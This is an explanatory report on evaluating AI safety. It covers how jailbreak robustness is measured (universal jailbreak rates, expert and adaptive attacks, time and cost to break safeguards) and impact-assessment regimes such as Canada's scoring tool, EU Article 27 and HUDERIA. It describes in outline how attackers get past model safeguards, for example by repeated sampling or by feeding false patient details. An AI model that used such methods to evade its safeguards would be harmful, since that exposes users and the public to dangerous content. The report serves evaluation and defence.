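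A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear material, explosives, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
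| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million attacks, that would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. The true number could well be zero, and 300,000 is only a rough upper limit because the team spread its draws evenly over 23 basic strategies.

The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had the same building blocks but knew which ones tended to work. Using the random rate to predict the expert's would have underestimated it by a factor of 12 for Grok and about 26 for Gemini.

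Random testing badly underestimated how often an expert's attacks would succeed, but it was much better at finding where the models were weak. Timm and colleagues compared success rates across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model, and the ranking was almost identical for random and expert attacks. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. A company may therefore be able to use a cheap random test to decide where to send its experts.

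### Comparing success rates

Suppose two companies offer chatbots to the clinics. One reports that 2% of attacks succeed, and the other reports 20%. The first company gave each attack one try, while the second gave each attack 50 tries and counted it as a success if any of them worked. If every attack on a given chatbot has the same chance of success per try, 64% of attacks on the first chatbot would succeed within 50 tries, compared with 20% on the second. The second chatbot would therefore be safer, even though its reported rate is ten times higher.

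Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of this kind, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of attacking a Llama 2 model. The researchers who ran it tried the first method under 49 settings, with eight replies for each, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 replies. For the second method, they ran a long search for the best wording but then took a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one.

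Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating a plain question. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given about 50 tries per request, with a baseline in which researchers asked each harmful question once, undisguised. Chouldechova's team instead asked one Llama 2 model each undisguised question 50 times, on a setting that made its replies very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored under 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the comparison is inexact, but much of the methods' apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra tries.

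Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The quantities that the exercises are meant to measure must be worth comparing, and each figure must validly measure its quantity. The study of 17 methods also had trouble with the second condition, because some of its "harmful" requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category, but answering a harmless request is not a safety failure.

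Definitions of success vary as well. FAR.AI's team counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, was relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The UK institute looks for jailbreaks that reliably extract forbidden information, with answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Both organisations report "universal jailbreaks", but an attack could meet one definition and fail the other. Graders also make mistakes, and if they make more on one model than on another, they can create a false difference between the models' results.

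Even the same attack can produce very different success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that most jailbreak methods have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds or worked examples, and that success depends heavily on them. They want researchers to publish the spread of results across many versions of an attack. A company that reports only one version may have unintentionally picked a weak one.

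A clinic manager can therefore compare two success rates only if the companies used the same requests, the same number of tries, the same rule for success and attackers of similar skill. In practice, one organisation usually has to test both products. For this reason, the manager can compare FAR.AI's figures with one another, but not with a percentage from a company's own report.

### Attackers who adapt

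Real attackers change their approach after a refusal. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker uses what the target does, or knowledge of how its defences work, to improve the next attempt. The success rate of an adaptive attack rises as it goes on, so early failures are weak evidence of how it will end.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers have to build a defence before attackers see it, and can test it only against known attacks. Attackers can then study the finished defence and design an attack for it. A filter may therefore block every attack it was tested against and still fail within a day of its release.

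Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that monitor conversations in real time to stop universal jailbreaks, are among the most heavily tested defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that faced thousands of hours of red teaming, and Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used red-teamers recruited through the bounty company HackerOne. The UK institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

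Testing on this scale is good evidence that a defence will stop casual attackers, but it can't show whether the defence will withstand a newly invented method. In February 2026, a month after *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

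FAR.AI left this technique out of its July test, along with every other method that uses the target's responses to search for a weakness. Timm and colleagues explain that such methods are powerful but often more complex and expensive, and that they plan to include them later. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply to an attacker who sends a prepared message, perhaps with a scripted follow-up, and doesn't adapt to the reply.

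Other testers had more success against GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published its safety report, and found none.

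Both results can be true, because OpenAI's repairs may have closed some of the gaps by the time FAR.AI started. The institute's experts could also learn from each failure, whereas FAR.AI used attacks that could not adapt. A reader who saw only FAR.AI's result might have concluded that nobody could break the model's safeguards.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this took computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. If Penligent's account is right, a few people then found universal jailbreaks in hours. A large amount of one kind of effort evidently doesn't make up for the absence of another, so a report that gives only the total effort, and not the kinds, leaves out something important.

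### How long experts need

The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Knowing that a skilled team can break a model therefore doesn't help anyone tell a good defence from a bad one, so the institute also records how long its experts take to break it.

The institute's best-known figures come from two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on whether they would help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

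The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is generous, because the institute compared two anonymous systems and did not say that one was the other's successor. It also wrote that progress had been uneven and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

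The differences can be just as large within one model. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's red team, which he leads, took about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to obtain other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on biology, and some of their filters cover only that. A developer's impressive result on biological weapons would therefore be no evidence of how the health chatbot handles questions about lethal doses of ordinary medicines.

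A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. The institute used results from the spring 2025 agent competition to compare models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

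More recent results are close to the seven-hour one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a figure for the final version.

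These times don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. The tests covered different kinds of misuse, and the attackers were improving too. A safeguard that held for six hours in 2026, against attackers with better tools and another year of experience, may be stronger than one that held for seven hours in 2025.

### Reporting the cost to break

Several researchers now want results to include how much time, how much money or how many messages an attacker needs. In its system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it already describes its aim as ensuring that attackers need considerable time and effort to find them.

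The simplest measure is the cost per success, which *TRACE* (2026) defines as the average amount spent on each request divided by the success rate. Suppose attackers send the health chatbot an average of 40 messages per request and succeed with 20% of requests. They need 40 / 0.2, or 200 messages per success. If they use 10 messages per request against the same model without safeguards and succeed with 80% of requests, they need 12.5. With the safeguards, attackers need 16 times as many messages per success.

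FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that someone using the organisation's toolkit would spend $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, or $24 if they were interested only in cyberattacks. The estimate is under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the other two models.

Figures like these are more useful than a pass or a fail because a company can compare them with its threat model. The chatbot company worried about a patient's relative with an evening to spend. If trained testers need 40 hours to get the chatbot to state a lethal dose, that person will very probably give up. If they need 10 minutes, the safeguards offer little protection. The figures also let engineers see whether a repair made attacks harder, even if it didn't stop them all.

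However, using a jailbreak can take much less time than finding one. The first person to break a model may need seven hours, but anyone who receives a copy can repeat the attack in minutes until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute result in the UK tests came from a weakness that someone else had already made public. A long discovery time therefore protects well against people working alone, but less well against people who share what they find. How long the protection lasts depends on how quickly the developer notices a leak and responds, which the discovery time doesn't measure.

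A single measured time is also a weak estimate of the average. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour, whatever has happened so far. About one search in ten would then finish within a tenth of the average time, and one in twenty would take more than three times the average. This is only a rough model because real experts learn as they go, but it is a reason to be cautious about any figure from one team on one occasion. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate, but would cost several times as much.

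When nobody finds a jailbreak, a dollar estimate of how hard one is to find partly reflects how much testing was done. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a statistical lower bound of this kind. By the 3/n rule, twice as many attempts without a jailbreak would roughly double such a bound, even if the model stayed the same. *TRACE*'s formula can't give an estimate in this case, because it would divide by a success rate of zero. A company that publishes a lower bound like this should say how many attempts it is based on.

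The prices also depend on the attacker's equipment. Timm and colleagues say their dollar figures assume someone who has their toolkit, and that for anyone else the figures show only which models are harder to break. Their calculation doesn't include the risk of being caught. They also did not directly check whether the answers they obtained were accurate, so an answer that costs $58 might only look useful.

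Researchers disagree about whether to combine an attack's success and the effort it took in one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the standard success rate counts a success on the first message the same as one that used up the attacker's whole budget. It proposes a score that gives full credit for a success on the first message and less credit with each extra step. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) would instead report compliance, severity, effort and sensitivity to settings separately, because a single score can hide what each contributes.

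Separate figures seem better for anyone deciding whether to use a system. A middling combined score could mean that half of all requests succeed immediately, or that nearly all succeed after a long effort. An account limit would do a lot to stop the second kind of attack but almost nothing to stop the first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also suggests plotting the share of requests that succeed against the number of tries. The clinics could then look up the success rate for the number of tries their account limits allow.

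A pass-or-fail test is still useful when only a failure would be strong evidence. FAR.AI's published minimum standard requires a model to resist common, widely available jailbreaks, which other developers' products already withstand. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that a model that fails is open to attacks its developer could have prevented. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems. The clinics could do the same with a short list of known tricks for getting a chatbot to reveal lethal doses. They would have good reason to reject any chatbot on which even one trick worked, but would still need to find out much more about a chatbot that passed.

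## What does a broader impact analysis involve?

For a system such as the clinics' health chatbot, impact analysts start with ordinary use rather than attacks. They describe the system and its setting, list everyone it affects and work out what each group could gain or lose. They then judge how likely and serious each harm is, choose safeguards and state the remaining risk. Finally, they put someone in charge of monitoring and set a date for review.

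### Working through the steps

The description has to cover the clinics as well as the software. Analysts need to know which languages patients write in, whether a nurse is on duty at night and what the chatbot will replace. They cannot tell whether the chatbot does more good than harm without comparing it with what patients would otherwise have. A fairly good answer at 3 a.m. may help a patient who would have had nobody to ask, but may leave a patient who would have spoken to a nurse worse off.

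The description should also set limits. Majumdar and colleagues want project teams to state at the start what they cannot allow the system to do. The clinics might decide that the chatbot must never advise someone with chest pain to wait until Monday.

The list of affected people includes patients, the relatives who type for them, and the nurses who handle the cases the chatbot passes on. It also includes non-users, such as a patient without a smartphone, who may wait longer on a phone line that now has fewer staff.

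For each group, the analysts write down benefits and harms as chains of events. For example, the chatbot reassures a patient with an infected wound, the patient puts off a visit, and the infection spreads. Each link is a claim that somebody can check. The clinics may already know how many patients with infected wounds come in late, and a small trial could show whether the chatbot changes that number.

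Then the analysts judge how likely and how severe each harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how it is distributed across groups. Suppose patients have 100,000 conversations with the chatbot in a year, 90,000 of them in English. It gives false reassurance once in 3,000 English conversations and once in 500 conversations in other languages. That makes 30 errors in English and 20 in other languages, or one per 2,000 conversations overall. The overall rate doesn't show that the tenth of conversations in other languages produce 40% of the errors.

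A common shortcut is to multiply each harm's likelihood by its severity and add up the results. If the analysts give a needless trip to hospital a severity of 1 and a death a severity of 1,000, then a thousand needless trips count the same as one death. Those weights may or may not be reasonable, so the analysis should state who chose them and why. It should also record separately whether each harm is reversible, because a needless trip may take up a patient's afternoon, while a missed stroke can cause permanent damage.

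The clinics can then choose safeguards. Suppose they pay a nurse to check risky conversations, and she catches 80% of the errors in English but can't read the other languages. Errors in English fall from 30 to 6, while the other 20 remain. The total falls from 50 to 26, but patients who write in other languages suffer 77% of the remaining errors. If the clinics reported only the total residual risk, the safeguard would look like a plain success. The clinics might hire interpreters, switch the chatbot off in languages it handles badly, or decide not to launch it.

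Monitoring needs a named person, a measurement and a threshold at which the clinics will act. For example, the clinics could ask every patient with an advanced infection whether the chatbot had advised them, and suspend the chatbot if more than an agreed number say yes. The review date matters because the first estimates will often be wrong and the company may change the model without telling the clinics.

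### Who takes part

No single profession can do all this. Engineers know how the chatbot fails, nurses know what patients do with bad advice, and lawyers know which duties the clinics owe. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire for automated decision systems, similarly recommends that government departments form a team from several disciplines. It also tells them to consult privacy officials and specialists in diversity and inclusion. Departments must involve lawyers at the concept stage, before they build or buy anything.

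Analysts should also consult affected people early, while their objections can still change the design. Current patients are easy to reach through the clinics, but finding people who don't use the chatbot takes more work, such as interviews in an emergency waiting room or meetings with a patients' organisation. Analysts will probably learn more by asking what someone did the last time they had a fever at night than by asking what they think of AI. Anyone who needs an interpreter to use the clinic will also need one for the consultation.

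The Canadian questionnaire asks whom the department consulted and at what stage, whether those people raised concerns, and how the department will record and address their feedback. These questions are a good minimum for any consultation because they make it harder for a company to report that it consulted people when it ignored what they said.

### Looking beyond the model's answers

Analysts also need a way to find harms they haven't thought of. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The capability layer covers what a system and its parts produce, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

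A capability test would measure how often the health chatbot answers questions about fever wrongly. To study human interaction, researchers would give the chatbot to parents and see whether they notice a wrong answer or act on it. A systemic study might compare emergency departments in towns with and without the chatbot. A chatbot could do well in the capability test and badly in the others, for instance if its answers were accurate but so long that frightened parents stopped reading.

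Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations tested capabilities, and far fewer examined human interaction or systemic effects. One likely reason is that a laboratory can run a capability test in an afternoon, while a comparison of towns may take years and need data that no AI developer has. They therefore suggested making model developers mainly responsible for evaluating capabilities, application makers for human interaction, and public bodies for systemic effects. Under this division, the model's developer would be mainly responsible for the chatbot's wrong answers, and the chatbot company for parents misreading correct ones.

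The layers don't say which harms to look for. Irene Solaiman and colleagues offer a checklist in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). They list seven categories that evaluators can study in the technical system itself:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
- privacy and data protection
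- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

Another five categories concern people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. A clinic manager would probably think of privacy without a checklist, but might well forget the people who read disturbing messages to train the chatbot's filter. A checklist can't rank these harms, though, and a team that gives every category equal space may make the most important ones hard to notice.

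### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government turns the analysis into a number. Its rules cover technology that helps or replaces an official who makes an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. The department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. In the May 2026 version of the tool, the points are as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
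|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, R. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15%, so the current score is 0.85 × R. Otherwise the current score is simply R. Dividing it by 169 gives a percentage, which sets the system's impact level:

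| Level | Impact | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. If it earns 65 of the 77 mitigation points, about 84%, a deduction brings its current score down to 78.2, or 46%, which moves it to Level II. The deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level.

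Under the 80% rule, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full deduction. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat separately requires some consultation, including with lawyers, but the score gives departments little reason to talk to the people they serve.

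Adding up the points also lets harmless features dilute a dangerous one. A system with the worst possible score for impact and zero in every other area would have 52 points, or 31%, and be rated Level II. No real system would score quite like that, since one that can ruin lives will usually score for its data and decisions too, but the total is still a poor guide to the worst thing a system might do.

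The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. They tell a department to choose the option with the lowest score when it doesn't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, a department that knows little about its system may get a lower risk score than one that has studied its system carefully.

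The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, covers a system that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score was also 30, so it received no deduction, and it was rated Level I. At that level it needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a policy affects different groups.

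The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so today's maximum doesn't apply. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. If the department used that edition, the system scored 24% for risk and 63% for mitigation, and three more risk points would have put it in Level II, which has different duties.

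The score's main purpose is to determine those duties. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review any system at Levels II to IV. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed systems at Levels I and II to make decisions without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to make senior officials more accountable and strengthen testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

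Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results. They have to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Carrying out the duties attached to a level doesn't lower it, so a department that wants a lower level has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

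### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The assessment does not use points or levels. The duty falls on deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, rather than on the company that made it. Deployers must consider the information that the maker gives them when they judge the risks.

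The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out an assessment for most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes areas such as education and employment. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Any deployer, public or private, must carry out an assessment for systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

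The assessment must contain six things:

1. How the deployer will use the system in its own work.
2. How long and how often it will use it.
3. Which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect.
4. What specific risks of harm those people face.
5. How humans will oversee the system.
6. What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

Article 27 omits several parts of the full set of steps. It doesn't require the deployer to describe benefits, so a reader can't judge whether the risks are worth taking. Its six required elements don't include consulting affected people, and the deployer doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The deployer must update the information if it finds that something has changed, but the article sets no date for a review.

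Article 27 might not require an assessment of the health chatbot at all. It probably would if a public hospital used the chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because Annex III covers emergency triage. If the chatbot counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device, no assessment would be required, since another part of the Act covers that kind of high-risk system.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also gave deployers more time by moving the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the deadline for older systems meant for public authorities is 2 August 2030. A welfare office could therefore use an unchanged system for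 years before it had to assess its effects on people's rights.

The same regulation reduced the paperwork for deployers who already have to write a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks of handling personal data. Many deployers are in this position, and they may now refer to parts of that study or copy them into their rights assessment. This saves work, but it could tempt a deployer to treat the rights assessment as just another privacy assessment. That could miss other harms, since a system can protect everyone's data and still refuse loans unfairly.

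The EU's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire, and deployers must send the completed form to the national authority that supervises AI products. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. If the official template requires deployers to explain how they judged each risk, the authority can compare one bank's reasoning with another's, but it would learn very little from ticked boxes.

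### Two methods without a legal trigger

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, published in May 2025, is an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It covers how an organisation should run its assessments and what each should record. The organisation decides when an assessment is necessary, who is responsible for it, who approves the result, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer attention. The record describes the system, its data and models, where the organisation will use it, who has an interest in it, its benefits and harms, and its failures and foreseeable misuse.

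The standard gives guidance instead of requirements, so a company can follow it but can't be certified against it. Auditors can certify companies against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including a duty to assess impacts. Certification shows that a company has a process for assessing impacts, but any particular chatbot could still be unsafe.

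The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a method called HUDERIA, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024. HUDERIA has four parts:

- In the context-based risk analysis, the team looks at what the system is for and how its makers will design and deploy it. The team uses this to decide how thorough the rest of the work should be.
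- The stakeholder engagement process identifies affected people and brings in their views.
- In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines each potential harm in detail, including its scale, how many people it would affect, whether they could recover and how probable it is.
- The mitigation plan sets out what the team will do about the harms and how people can seek a remedy.

The team then repeats the work as the system and its setting change. Governments can adopt or adapt the method, but nobody has to use it.

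Under HUDERIA, the team rates each harm separately, which avoids the dilution in Canada's total. If the chatbot might cause a few deaths among patients who write in Vietnamese, that harm is still rated grave however well the system does on everything else. But two teams could rate the same harm differently, and an official with 500 systems to supervise can't easily sort the reports, whereas Canada's score allows this in seconds. A government could use a score to decide how much scrutiny a system gets and a method like HUDERIA to carry out that scrutiny, as long as one severe harm was enough to trigger the full assessment.

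### What researchers wrote for NeurIPS

The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 are the best-known test of what people write when they have to predict the effects of their own work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyses a sample of them. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collects the statements from all the conference's papers.

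The statements ranged in length from several paragraphs to a note that the requirement did not apply to the work. Some authors named a group of people and a way the research could hurt them, while others wrote little more than that better algorithms help many applications. Authors were also more willing to discuss benefits than harms.

This is unsurprising because authors wanted reviewers to accept their papers, and a frank account of possible harm seemed more likely to hurt their chances than help. Many also had no specific system or setting to describe. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train models can't list the people it will affect the way a clinic can. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer expectations and guidance, and more openness and discussion.

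The checklist that replaced the statements in 2021 included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts on society, and authors could answer no if they gave a reason. The checklist brings harms to the attention of authors who might have written only about benefits, but ticking a box takes much less thought than writing a paragraph. The conference's experience is weaker evidence about impact analysis of finished products, where the analysts know who the users are and can return a year later to see what happened.

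### Three objections

Critics object that much of impact analysis is speculation. Nobody knew in advance how people would use chatbots, and a table of likelihoods can make guesses look like measurements. The vaguer NeurIPS statements support this complaint. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly agrees, since it warns that the risks of automated decisions are hard to foresee during development and tells departments to keep reviewing them.

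The best reply to this objection is to make predictions that can turn out wrong. Clinics can check the prediction that "fewer than 30 patients a year will delay urgent care because of the chatbot", whereas "the chatbot may affect health outcomes" is too vague to be useful. Even a bad estimate is useful if it helps them decide what to measure. The objection still mostly holds for rare or slow effects, such as nurses gradually losing skills, and there analysts should give a wide range or admit that they don't know.

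A more serious problem is that, under all four instruments, the organisation that wants to use the system can usually write its own assessment. In Canada, a low score also saves a department work, so officials have a reason to interpret doubtful answers generously. The government tries to counter this mainly through publication, peer review and the power to request supporting documents.

Peer review has an obvious gap, however, because whether a system is reviewed depends on its score. If a department wrongly puts its system at Level I, the experts who might have noticed the mistake will not review it. Readers of the published results could still catch the mistake, but only if they know the system well enough to doubt the answers. Random checks of Level I assessments would close much of this gap at modest cost, since the chance of an inspection would give officials a reason to answer carefully.

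The last complaint is that an assessment can't stop a project. An organisation can write an honest account of severe harm, file it and go ahead. Article 27 requires a deployer to notify the authority of the assessment's results but doesn't make it wait for approval. Canada's earlier directive went further for systems at Level IV, the highest level, which ministers had to approve and could presumably refuse.

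Defenders can answer that an assessment gives other people information they can act on. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain documents about an AI system through the supervising authority when they need them for their work. A bank that predicted its system would treat some applicants unfairly, and used it anyway, would find it hard to claim it didn't know, though this may help applicants only after they have been refused a loan.

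The clinics could do better without any new law. Before the analysis starts, they could agree on which findings would stop the launch and give the decision to a panel of people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch. The panel could also include patients, some of whom write in the languages the chatbot handles worst.

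## How are the two combined in one safety assessment?

A panel deciding whether to launch the health chatbot needs to know how much harm it will probably do. Estimating that takes both the impact analysts, who know roughly what patients will ask, and the red team, who know how the chatbot fails.

The impact analysts usually start a combined assessment by giving the red team a list of harms in order of severity, with the groups most exposed to each. For example, if many patients at a clinic write in Vietnamese and the clinic's nurse can't read it, the red team should test dosing questions in Vietnamese before it tests for insults.

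The red team's findings then replace some of the analysts' guesses. Testing may show that a harm the analysts thought unlikely takes only five minutes to cause, or that one everybody feared takes an expert a week. The red team will also find some problems that nobody had listed. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a formal process for this exchange, in which testers use knowledge of the setting to decide what to try next, and each fault they find prompts a reassessment of the whole system's risks.

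Both teams then correct their findings with data from real use. Patients will ask questions that no tester thought of, and some harms the analysts worried about will rarely happen.

### 200 harmful answers a month

Suppose the company sells the chatbot to clinics across the country, and patients have 2 million conversations with it each month. About 0.5% of these, or 10,000, are about chest pain. In 2% of those, the chatbot doesn't ask about the warning signs of a heart attack before telling the patient to wait.

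2,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 200 harmful answers a month

That is one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, which sounds much better than 200 a month.

The company can get the first two numbers from its logs, but clinicians have to read real conversations to find the third. If they read 1,000 conversations about chest pain and find 20 harmful answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the monthly total from 120 to 310. Before launch there are no real conversations, so the company has to rely on testers who pose as ordinary patients, then check the resulting estimate in a small trial.

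The panel also needs to know how severe the harm is. If half of the 200 patients follow the advice, and one in 50 of those is having a heart attack, two people a month will delay urgent treatment. If the advice were about mild rashes instead, 100 people might itch for a few extra days. The panel could reasonably launch the chatbot while engineers were still working on the rash fault, but not while they were still working on the heart attack fault.

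It also matters who gets the harmful answers, because the rate can be much higher in some languages than it is overall. If conversations in languages other than English produced more than half of the 200 harmful answers, the company could avoid those by launching only in English. But some of the excluded patients may have no other way to get advice at night, so the panel would have to ask what those patients would do instead.

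The estimate so far doesn't use the red team's success rate, and it shouldn't. Suppose the red team got the chatbot to play down chest pain in 20% of attempts by feeding it false information about the patient's health. Using 20% instead of 2% would raise the estimate to 2,000 harmful answers a month, which is ten times too high because hardly any patients try to trick a chatbot into playing down their symptoms. The red team's success rate can also be too low. For example, a team of fluent English speakers might never trigger a mistake that the chatbot makes whenever a frightened patient misspells "chest".

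Deliberate attacks need a separate estimate. Suppose 50 people a month try to get a lethal dose out of the chatbot, each making 20 attempts, and the red team's best attack works 1% of the time. If they all know that attack, each has an 18% chance of success, so about nine a month would succeed. The red team's rate belongs in this calculation because these users are attackers. The panel may well worry more about those nine than about the 200.

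After engineers fix a problem, both teams need to assess the system again. Suppose the engineers add a rule that sends any conversation mentioning chest pain to a nurse, and it catches 90% of the relevant conversations. The 200 harmful answers should fall to about 20, but the number may be higher, because odd phrasing that gets past the rule may also confuse the chatbot. The red team should therefore test the rule with slang and misspellings, and the impact analysts should look at the nurses' workload. If the rule also catches 21,000 conversations about other things, the nurses will have 30,000 extra cases a month, or about 1,000 a day, and other patients will wait longer.

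### NIST's three-part test

The US standards institute NIST has tried combining the methods on working products in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test for each application: model testing to confirm what it is supposed to do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people use it normally. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

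The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which represented any information a system should withhold, including private data and dangerous knowledge. In another, a meal planner had to respect people's diets, and its mistakes represented failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represented the risk of confident falsehoods. For example, red teamers could try to make it give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

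NIST (2025) counted a rule as broken if an application either revealed something forbidden or withheld something permitted, so no application could pass by refusing everything. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. Even with such simple tasks, annotators couldn't tell in 111 of 741 cases whether an application had broken a rule.

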